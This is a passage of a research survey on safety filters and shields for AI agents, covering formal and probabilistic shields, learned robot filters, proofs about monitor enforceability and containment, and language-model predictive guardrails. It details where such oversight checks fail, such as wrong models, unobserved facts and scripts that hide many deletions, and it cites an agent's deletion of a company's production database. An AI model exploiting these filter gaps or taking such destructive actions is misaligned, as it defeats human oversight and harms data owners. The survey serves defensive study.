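In all four cases, the experimenters had access to the simulator. Their abstractions of the grid worlds were exact, and the Seaquest shield read the simulator's internal state, while the agent had only the screen images. The experiments are good evidence that a shield works when its model is right, but the experimenters did not test a shield with a wrong model.

Suppose the valve in the small tank sometimes raises the level by 3, but the shield's abstraction allows only for rises of 1 or 2. Opening the valve at level 3 is then dangerous, since three rises of 3 would bring the level to 12. Opening it is safe only at level 0, where three such rises would bring the level to 9, still below 10. In general, if the largest possible rise is *r*, the highest safe level for opening the valve is 9 − 3*r*. A shield computed for *r* = 2 would wrongly allow opening at levels 1, 2 and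 3, and checking its proof would not reveal the mistake, because the proof assumes the abstraction is correct.

The first rise of 3 would show that the abstraction was wrong, but the valve would then have to stay open for two more steps. A shield that followed Alshiekh and colleagues' construction exactly would also stop blocking actions at that point. The construction counts any event that the abstraction rules out as a win for the system, and moves the game to a "paradise state", where every action counts as safe. This makes sense for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the abstraction. A developer could instead treat such an event as an alarm and shut the agent down.

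A designer who is unsure about the valve could choose a larger *r* to be safe. If the real maximum is 2 and the abstraction uses 3, the tank will never overflow, but the shield will needlessly block opening the valve at levels 1, 2 and 3. If the abstraction uses 4, the formula gives −3, so the shield will block opening the valve at every level and nobody can fill the tank. Including more possibilities in a model reduces the risk of false negatives, but it can make the filter block harmless actions.

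Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They see no way around this when a rule permits an action in some states and forbids it in others, because a filter without a model can't tell which case it is in. A filter could enforce an act rule that doesn't depend on the state, such as "never open the valve", without a model of the tank, but the tank would then stay empty.

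### Limits on the probability of harm

These shields block any action that could lead to a forbidden state, however unlikely that is. Suppose the tank's valve raises the level by 2 only once in a hundred steps and by 1 otherwise. Opening it at level 4 causes an overflow only if the level rises by 2 three times in a row. The chance of that is one in a million, but the shield still blocks the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more permissive kind of shield. This shield's model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

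For each action *a*, their program calculates *v*(*a*), the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state if the agent takes *a* and then makes the safest choices available. The shield has a threshold δ between 0 and 1, and allows *a* if

δ × *v*(*a*) ≤ *v**,

where *v** is the value for the safest action in that state. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. Since the rule compares actions with each other, at least one is always allowed, even in a state where all of them are dangerous. A fixed limit might block them all.

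When the safest action carries no risk, a shield with a ratio-based rule blocks every action that carries any risk, unless δ is exactly 0, because any multiple of zero is zero. Keeping the tank's valve closed can never cause an overflow, so this shield would block opening it even when the chance of an overflow is one in a million.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots in a warehouse. They did not assume they knew how the other moving agents would behave, so they observed them in small settings and used counts of their behaviour to estimate probabilities. They also left out anything that affected only the score, which made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full ones. In both tests, the shielded agents broke the safety rule less often and performed better than unshielded ones. The calculated risks are exact for the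 model, so Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of these risks depends only on the model's quality. In these tests, that quality depended partly on how well the counts from small settings predicted behaviour in larger ones.

Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long run. The chance of an eventual accident is also often 100%, whichever action the agent takes now, so calculating it may not help distinguish safe actions from risky ones. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, therefore calculated risk over a limited horizon while the agent was running. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake, where each player steers a growing snake and loses by colliding. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent won about 96% of its games after training, compared with about 54% for the unshielded agent.

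Each calculation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon. An earlier shield for a similar game, which covered every state in advance with a horizon of 10, had taken about six hours to compute. A shorter horizon saves time but can miss a danger. In the small tank, a horizon of two steps would allow the valve to be opened at level 5, which can lead to an overflow on the third step. Three steps are enough, but the designer can know that only by knowing how long the valve has to stay open.

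Limiting each action's risk also does not solve the problem Jackson and Smith raised with their two skiers, that several permitted risks can add up to one that is too high. A shield could address this by limiting the probability of harm over the whole run. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with agents that would have stayed within it.

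The proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with one safe action and one that is certain to cause harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to cause harm. The shield receives only what happens in the room the agent enters. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, the agent that would choose it in both exceeds the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would choose it only in that room and therefore meets the limit. Heck and colleagues show that there is a similar example for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The problem disappears with a limit of zero, because the shield can block the harmful action in both rooms.

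So even with a complete model of the environment, a filter may lack information it needs about what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Designers can assume that the agent would have made the safest choices in those cases, but the resulting shield can exceed the limit. If they assume the worst about the agent instead, the shield stays within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' tests it allowed no more than an ordinary shield would.

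Their own solution starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds the agent's proposed choices one at a time, whenever the total risk would stay within the limit. In the two-room example, it would eventually allow the harmful action in only one room, and the order of the agent's proposals would determine which one. The shield changes only between runs, since adding choices during a run could break the guarantee.

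In a simulated corridor with slippery floors and a pit, an agent that ignored safety fell into the pit 12.5% of the time without a shield, which was already within a limit of 20%. An ordinary shield still allowed only 2% of its actions, while Heck and colleagues' shield allowed about 94%. They also tested a version of Jansen and colleagues' shield that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. In a model of power management, that version left one agent's risk at 47.9%, the same as with no shield, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. Heck and colleagues' shield met all three limits and allowed 79% to 87% of the agent's actions. These guarantees depend on knowing the full Markov decision process, including its probabilities.

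Other shields learn part of their model while they run, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or start with a model that allows for later discoveries. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues took the second approach in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), for a robot that finds obstacles as it moves. They computed a separate shield in advance for each safety rule that might apply and combined the relevant ones whenever the robot's sensors detected something new. Each update took at most a few seconds on average and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch.

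The robot never broke a safety rule in the experiments, but the designers had to supply a model of how it moves and a finite list of the rules it might need. The shield also treated everywhere beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe. This works for a robot because it can approach an unknown area and sense what is there before entering. A coding agent often cannot find out everything a command will do without running it, so a filter that treated every unknown effect as unsafe would block much of the agent's ordinary work.

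## Why prediction is harder in an open environment

The water tank had 40 states, and the water could rise by one of two amounts at each step, so a program could work through everything that might happen. Nobody can do that for the systems a coding agent works in. An open environment differs from the tank in several ways, and each makes forecasts worse.

### What makes an environment open

The filter may be unable to observe the facts that make an action harmful. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. Over 20 trials, a filter with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera always lifted it in time, while one with only the ordinary camera failed 85% of the time. In another task, the arm tipped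 an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A world model that used only the ordinary camera could recognise a spill once it happened, but couldn't determine beforehand whether the bottle held any rice. When the bottle was full, this model estimated less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. Similarly, a `volumeDelete` request doesn't show what the volume contains.

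High accuracy can hide this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera labelled 87% of the wax images correctly, but Kim and colleagues estimate that those images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. When most images are safe, a classifier can score well and still miss many of the unsafe ones.

The environment may also behave in ways the model doesn't include. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. Existing types of filter built on that model let the car hit an obstacle because the model underestimated how far the car would travel in each step.

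Other people and programs respond to what an agent does, and their responses can make a correct model out of date. Any model that treated `volumeDelete` as immediate became wrong when Railway added its 48-hour delay. A shield prepares for the worst response, which works when the environment can only raise the water level by 1 or 2. But someone who receives an email can do almost anything, including deleting a database, so a filter that prepared for the worst response would block every email.

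Some effects arrive long after the action that made them unavoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one run, the red blocks began to tip at step 14 and were certain to fall, but they had not fully fallen by step 21. A filter that looked only five steps ahead would not have predicted the failure in time to prevent it.

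A coding agent's action can also be a program. Suppose an agent proposes to run `cleanup.py`, which fetches a list of volumes from a server and deletes every volume that no service has used for a month. The command is one line long and doesn't name any volumes. To predict its effects, a filter would have to work out what the script does and what the list will contain when the script fetches it. Approving this one command could allow hundreds of deletions. By contrast, the filter on Nakamura and colleagues' real robot arm checked a small movement 15 times a second, so it could step in partway through a task.

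### The frame and qualification problems

AI researchers encountered an early version of this difficulty when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, a program with only these rules can't conclude that the object is still blue, because the rules don't state whether moving an object also changes its colour. Someone has to add a statement that it doesn't, and do the same for almost every combination of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that would take nearly 100,000 statements.

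The usual solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Weld and Etzioni's planner relied on a similar assumption. Such assumptions were hard to formalise because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, so researchers had to develop logics that allow exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

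Someone still has to identify the exceptions. If a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, the cup's location changes and the room's temperature doesn't. If there is a spoon in the cup, it moves too. PocketOS's backups, like the spoon, were affected by an action on the thing that contained them. Predicting such indirect effects is called the ramification problem. According to *Frame Problem*, the philosopher John Haugeland asked how to keep track of the important ones without constantly checking for them.

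Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to an action's consequences. Telling a robot to consider only relevant facts doesn't help, because relevance depends on context. When a robot takes a cup off a shelf, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus added that recognising the context also requires judging relevance, which leads to a regress. One reply is that a machine need not be perfect, because people also fail to foresee consequences. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where the machine should stop looking.

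A filter's task is somewhat easier than the robot's, because the filter's specification defines which results matter. The filter has to predict whether an action will delete customer data, but not everything else the action will change. Still, almost any fact could affect whether the data is lost, such as the permissions of a forgotten token. Philosophers also disagree about how far the frame problem applies to systems that don't store their knowledge as sentences, such as neural networks.

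McCarthy and Hayes also described what is now called the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to have its usual effect. In their example, someone looks up a phone number and dials it to start a conversation. But the page might be missing, the phone system might be out of order, or the other person might have fallen ill, and one can always think of more exceptions. They suggested using rules about what normally happens. Such rules work well for a planner that can try again when a call fails, but they are riskier for a filter, because the exceptions may be the cases where an action does harm. For example, deleting a storage volume that no service uses is normally harmless, but not if it holds the only copy of a company's records.

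### How errors grow with the horizon

A model that is nearly always right about the next step can still be unreliable over many steps. If each prediction is correct with probability *q* and errors are independent, all *n* predictions in a chain are correct with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.99, that probability is 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. To get all 100 steps right 95% of the time, the model could make only about one error per 2,000 steps.

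Errors are often not independent, and the formula's estimate can then be too high or too low. It underestimates the average accuracy of chains when errors cluster, as they did in the slippery zone, where a single mistake about speed affected every step. Suppose a model is always right in 99 environments out of 100 and always wrong in the other one. It gets 99% of steps right and 99% of chains, however long they are, but every forecast it makes in the hundredth environment is wrong.

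The formula overestimates the chance of a fully correct forecast when accuracy falls at later steps. Accuracy can fall because a long forecast may reach situations unlike those in the training data. If per-step accuracy drops from 99% to 97% after 20 steps, the chance of getting all 50 steps right falls from 61% to 33%. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues limited the sequences that their model generated to 25 steps to keep them from drifting too far from its training data.

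A filter can give the right verdict even if some details of its forecast are wrong. If it mispredicts the size of a log file but correctly predicts that the database will remain intact, the verdict is unaffected. Verdicts can therefore be right more often than whole chains of predictions.

Independence also matters if a designer trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. If three models each make errors independently on 1% of predictions, all three will be wrong at once only one time in a million. But models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. UNISafe, one of the filters that Cao and Bansal tested, used disagreement in this way. Its warning score barely changed when the car entered the slippery zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

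### Shields that learn their model

If nobody can supply a model, a program can try to learn one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this for agents that learn by trial and error. The program arranges the agent's past actions and their results in a tree, then merges points that seem to behave alike, provided that a long enough series of events has followed both. It uses the resulting simplified model to compute a shield, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did, and regularly updates the model and the shield as the agent gains experience. Because of the merging, the shield can block an action that the agent has never tried in a particular situation if that action went badly in a similar one.

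If the program has no evidence about an action, the shield allows it. Blocking all untried actions would prevent the agent from learning, but allowing them means the agent may have to cause an accident before the shield can prevent similar ones.

Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, training agents 30 times on each. In every task, agents with the shield averaged the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing game, the shield reduced such episodes by about 77%. In a grid world with a second robot that moved at random, they fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and agents trained with the shield avoided collisions in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for agents trained without one. Waga and colleagues think the merging probably blocked some useful exploration. In a taxi task, the shield raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

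They prove that the shield enforces its rule if the learned model includes everything the real system can do and gives the correct result each time. They argue that the model will eventually meet this condition for the actions the shield allows, provided that the agent tries all of them in long enough episodes and that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover early training, when the agent is having the accidents that the model learns from. A simulated car can crash thousands of times without harm, but PocketOS had only one production database, so an agent couldn't safely learn from accidents there.

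### Learned filters for robots

This kind of shield needs a manageable number of states, which raw camera images don't provide. Nakamura and colleagues developed a "latent safety filter" to deal with this. A neural network compresses each image into a latent, which is a set of numbers, and a world model predicts the next latent from the current one and a proposed action. A classifier then gives each latent *z* a score ℓ(*z*), which is negative if a failure has already happened. To recognise failures that are still to come, the filter also uses a value *V*:

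*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z′*)}.

Here *z′* is the latent that the model predicts after action *a*. *V* is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The calculation resembles the one for a shield, but there are too many possible latents to check each one, so a neural network learns to approximate *V* by trial and error inside the world model. When the robot proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent and checks its value. If the value isn't above a small threshold, the filter substitutes the action it rates safest.

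Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, starting from 250 states in which an exact controller could avoid a crash. Their filter's safety controller avoided a crash in 240 of them, compared with 246 for one trained with the car's true position and dynamics. In the simulation with the coloured blocks, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter, down from 36% without it. They also had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles, using a controller trained on unsafe demonstrations. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out.

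The filter's training data for this task consisted of 1,300 runs with a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which an operator picked up the bag and spilled some of the Skittles. The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, which came in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that it recognised the similarity between the bags but had no data on how the new ones moved. Missing data can also make a filter too strict. When the researchers trained the car's model on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid a crash only by turning right.

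Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee in practice, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of *V* may all contain errors. Even a proof about the latents would not automatically apply to the real system. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent, in which case the filter must treat both the same way. The paper compares three designs and finds that a separate encoder trained only on safety labels rejects the fewest safe actions.

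Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's errors while the robot is moving. At each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one it infers from the latest camera images. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the worst state within that radius. They tested it in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, it prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters.

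Their guarantee covers how often the prediction error stays within the radius, but not whether the robot is safe. With the settings from their simulated arm test, it implies at least a 95% chance that the error stays within the radius for at least 53% of the steps in a 100-step run. As runs get longer, this share approaches 70%. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to calibrate the filter, but they may not once the filter starts to intervene.

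The filter starts with the largest radius allowed, but later becomes more cautious only when it observes errors. This can work for a car that starts to slip and still has time to steer away. With `volumeDelete`, the filter might not observe an error until the data was gone.

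## What has been proved about filters and world models

The robots' filters made mistakes because their world models were incomplete or wrong, and better data might prevent some of those mistakes. Computer scientists have proved more general results about what a monitor can enforce and what a capable agent must have learned. Each proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for an agent in an open environment.

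### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor receives each step before the program takes it and can remember earlier steps. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Firewalls work this way, and so does an action filter that makes no forecasts.

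Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, and not on other runs the program might have produced.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they are the kind of rule that Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce. "Never delete customer data" is a safety property, but "never cause permanent loss of customer data" is not, if someone might always still find a copy. PocketOS's data was missing for days before Railway restored it, and a monitor could not have known during that time whether the loss was permanent.

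A ban on leaking information fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a patient's file and then orders a blue folder. If it would have ordered a red one for a patient with a different illness, the order reveals something about the file, but nobody can discover that from this run alone. A ban on counterfactual harm also fails, because a monitor that only watches the agent's steps could not calculate such harm, although a filter with a causal model could.

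When a monitor can't enforce the rule its designer wants, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. For example, it could stop the agent from sending anything after reading a file, which would prevent the leak but also block harmless orders. Schneider points out that the strictest possible rule forbids every run.

There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program doesn't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's setting to separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A coding agent can create the same problem by scheduling a deletion on another company's server. Stopping the agent afterwards would not stop the deletion, so the filter would have to block the request that schedules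 it.

To do that, the filter must recognise what the request will lead to, and the theorem doesn't show that it can. Schneider assumes that the monitor checks each step with a test that a program can always finish computing. Even for a simple ban on sending messages after reading a file, the designer has to find every way of sending a message. For an outcome rule, the test would be something like "Will this step destroy customer data?"

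### Whether a program can always predict harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no program can answer such questions in every case. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. The new proof shows that a perfect harm detector would be able to:

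1. Suppose a program called `Harm` always finishes, and correctly reports whether running any given program on any given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, `HaltHarm`, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then runs `HarmHumans`, a procedure that is certain to harm people.
3. `HaltHarm` harms people if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, `HaltHarm` never reaches the harmful procedure.
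4. The verdict of `Harm` on `HaltHarm` would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since no program can reveal that in every case, `Harm` can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as allowing a program to run if and only if it will not harm people. Containment would require `Harm`, so they conclude that a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human, cannot be contained if it can run any program that a computer can run.

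The proof has little to do with harm as such. If `HarmHumans` is replaced with an instruction to print the letter A, the same steps show that no program can always predict whether another program will print an A.

The words "if and only if" are essential, because a filter may block whatever it can't decide. For example, it could allow a program only after finding a proof that the program is harmless, and block it if the search takes longer than a minute. If the proofs rest on a correct model, this filter has no false negatives, and Turing's result doesn't rule it out. The result does imply that the filter will have infinitely many false positives. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add them to a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would be the impossible `Harm`. But the theorem doesn't show whether any of the blocked harmless programs would be useful, which determines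 whether blocking everything uncertain is practical.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions may be possible, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". One of them, Iyad Rahwan, speaks more strongly in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, calling the containment algorithm in effect "unusable". CSER, a research centre on existential risk, replies in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on making future AI systems safe. Engineers already prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, are correct. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change.

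The theorem is also about judging a whole program before it starts. A filter that inspects each action doesn't need to predict whether *T* will stop. It can let `HaltHarm` run, and block `HarmHumans` if the program ever gets that far. The theorem is more relevant to a script like `cleanup.py`, if the filter has to approve the script as a whole and can't check the requests it sends. Even then, the filter could limit the script to ten minutes and run a copy for that long to find out what it does. The halting problem would no longer be an obstacle, but the filter would need a copy of every server and person that the script deals with.

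The proof also assumes that `HarmHumans` does harm. In the PocketOS case, the difficulty was knowing that calling `volumeDelete` on that particular volume would do harm. The theorem therefore provides no evidence on whether a filter needs broad understanding of the world.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If the title were literally true, and "model" meant something that makes predictions, any filter that reliably kept an agent's environment safe would have to contain a world model.

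Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem proves much less. The theorem concerns a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment, a measure of how unpredictable the environment's state is. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that such a regulator must be deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed set of responses as a model of the system. But the regulator may respond to every state with the same action, in which case its responses contain no information about the system.

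A filter that blocks everything is a regulator of this kind. If only the agent can change the environment, the filter keeps the environment in a single state, which has zero entropy. By the theorem's standard, the filter would count as a good regulator and as a model, although it can't predict anything. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee safety, because an outcome can be both perfectly predictable and harmful, as when the agent destroys a database in every run.

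### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. They prove that if an agent can achieve many different goals, an observer can calculate these probabilities from how it chooses between goals.

The agent's environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible harm. The agent never chooses at random.

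A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent must meet a regret condition, which limits how much worse it does than the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

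Now suppose a researcher wants to find *p*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Take action *a* first. Then go to *s* and take action *a* there, *N* times in all, and arrive in *s′* at most *k* times.
- Take a different action *b* first. Then do the same, but arrive in *s′* more than *k* times.

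The agent can't influence *p*, so it does best by picking whichever result is more likely, and its first action reveals its choice. When *k* is low, more than *k* arrivals is more likely. As the researcher raises *k*, a perfect agent switches to the other option when *k* is close to *N* × *p*. With 100 attempts and a probability of 0.3, it switches when *k* reaches 30, and dividing 30 by 100 gives the probability. The researcher can find the switch in about seven questions by halving the range of possible values each time.

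An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Making *N* attempts requires a goal of depth 2*N* + 1, so *n* is 201 in this example. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can handle deeper goals. If an agent meets the condition for deep enough goals, its choices must encode an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

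The bound is much less informative about rare events. If *p* is one in a thousand, the same agent's error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times *p*. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the regret condition. But a filter that guards against very severe harms may have to start blocking actions when the probability of harm is as low as one in a thousand.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's regret condition, so the method can work even where the theorem does not apply. The experiment is evidence that the method can recover a world model from an agent's choices.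 It is not evidence that agents built without a world model acquire one, because these agents were built with explicit world models.

The result doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. To reach a certain state immediately after its first action, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices may provide no information about the probabilities.

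They also caution that the theorem doesn't show how an agent works. The probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's choices, but the agent doesn't necessarily use those probabilities to plan, and the proof doesn't settle what the agent can be said to know.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The new proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two options always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The error bound is also weaker, rising from about 0.048 to 0.074 with 100 attempts, *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

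Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The researcher can ask the agent to choose between one arrival in *s′* and several failures in a row to arrive there. If *p* is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures (probability 0.343) to one arrival, but prefers one arrival to four failures (probability 0.240). From these two choices alone, the researcher can infer that *p* is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

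The extended theorem also covers agents that can't fully observe their environment, even though such an agent may never determine which state it is in. It holds for them because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so moving at random is as good a way as any to reach *s*. The agent needs the probabilities only for its first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than the true state. An agent that always receives the same observation can be optimal for such goals without any model. Similarly, a filter whose rule was "the server must report success" would need much less information than one whose rule was "the data must still exist".

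### From agents to filters

A filter doesn't fit this framework, because it has no goals and can only allow or block actions. But a similar argument applies if someone can change the filter's threshold. The argument below is an illustration, not a published theorem.

Suppose a filter correctly applies the rule "block when the probability of harm exceeds *t*" for every value of *t*. A tester submits the same command repeatedly, changing only the threshold. If the command's probability of harm is 0.3, the first four answers are as follows.

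| Threshold *t* | Verdict | Range left for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Allow | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Block | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Allow | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Allow | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers fix the probability to within 1/1,024. The filter's verdicts therefore contain an accurate forecast, however the filter works internally. If it applied the rule consistently to a mistaken estimate, the ten answers would reveal that estimate instead.

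This works even if the filter looks only one step ahead. A one-step agent compares actions with each other, so its choices may show only which action it rates higher. The filter instead compares a probability with a threshold, so the tester can estimate that probability by changing the threshold and seeing when the filter's decision changes.

With one fixed threshold *t*, the filter gives one bit of information about the command. If *t* is 0.001, a block could mean that the probability of harm is 0.002 or that harm is certain. An act rule such as "never delete a storage volume" gives even less information about consequences.

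A tester can still learn something from a fixed rule by varying the situation. The shield for the small water tank allows the valve to open at level 3 but not at level 4. The highest safe level is 9 − 3*r*, where *r* is the largest rise in the shield's model, so *r* must be 2. The tester can't learn from the shield's verdicts how often the water rises by that much, because this kind of shield ignores probabilities.

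If the filter also judges scripts correctly, a tester can work out the probability that a command does harm, even though the filter's threshold is fixed. The tester could put the command in a script that runs it with probability *q* and otherwise does nothing. If the command has a 0.2 probability of doing harm, the script's probability of doing harm is 0.2 × *q*. With a threshold of 0.001, the filter should allow the script when *q* is at most 0.005 and block it above that. The tester can vary *q* to find where the verdict changes, then divide 0.001 by that value to get 0.2.

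A probability of harm contains much less information than the model in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which gives the probability of every possible next state. To recover all of those probabilities, the tester would have to change the specification as well as the threshold, forbidding each possible next state in turn. With 1,000 possible states and ten questions for each, that would take 10,000 answers for a single action. Whether a probability of harm counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term loosely and adopts a broad definition that lets a model capture only some aspects of an environment.

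Whether the result for agents extends to filters therefore depends on how general the filter is. An agent's choices reveal a world model because the agent can pursue many goals, and a filter's verdicts would do the same if it could correctly enforce many different specifications. A company that wants to protect one database needs only a few rules, so its filter may contain only a small part of such a model. One correct verdict is almost no evidence of a model, since a filter that blocked the PocketOS deletion might have predicted the loss of the bookings or might block every deletion. A tester could learn more by checking whether the filter also blocks deletion of the abandoned disk.

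## How well language models predict the harm an action will do

Nobody can list every fact that a filter might need in an open environment, but a language model has already learned many of them from training text that includes software manuals, accident reports and accounts of how businesses work. A predictive guardrail is an action filter that forecasts what an action will do, usually with a language model, and then judges the forecast. Researchers tested several predictive guardrails in 2026. Some safety scores were close to perfect, but in one experiment a filter also earned a high score by acting on the opposite of its forecasts.

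### From a forecast to a verdict

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent has to get a Python project running. The project's requirements don't mention a virtual environment (a separate Python installation for one project), so the agent may try to change the base Python version that the whole computer uses. The project would then run, but the computer's package manager and other critical services depend on the old version, and repairing them might mean reinstalling the operating system.

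For each proposed action, SafePred gives a language model the action, a text description of the current screen, the user's task, a list of written safety policies, and the agent's current plan and most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments). The model first forecasts the immediate changes on the screen, which in the Python example would be a new version number and a project that starts. It then forecasts longer-term effects, such as whether the action will help to complete the task or create an obstacle that nobody can remove. This long-term forecast is a general judgement with no fixed horizon. The model doesn't simulate the later steps one by one because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when the environment can change at any point.

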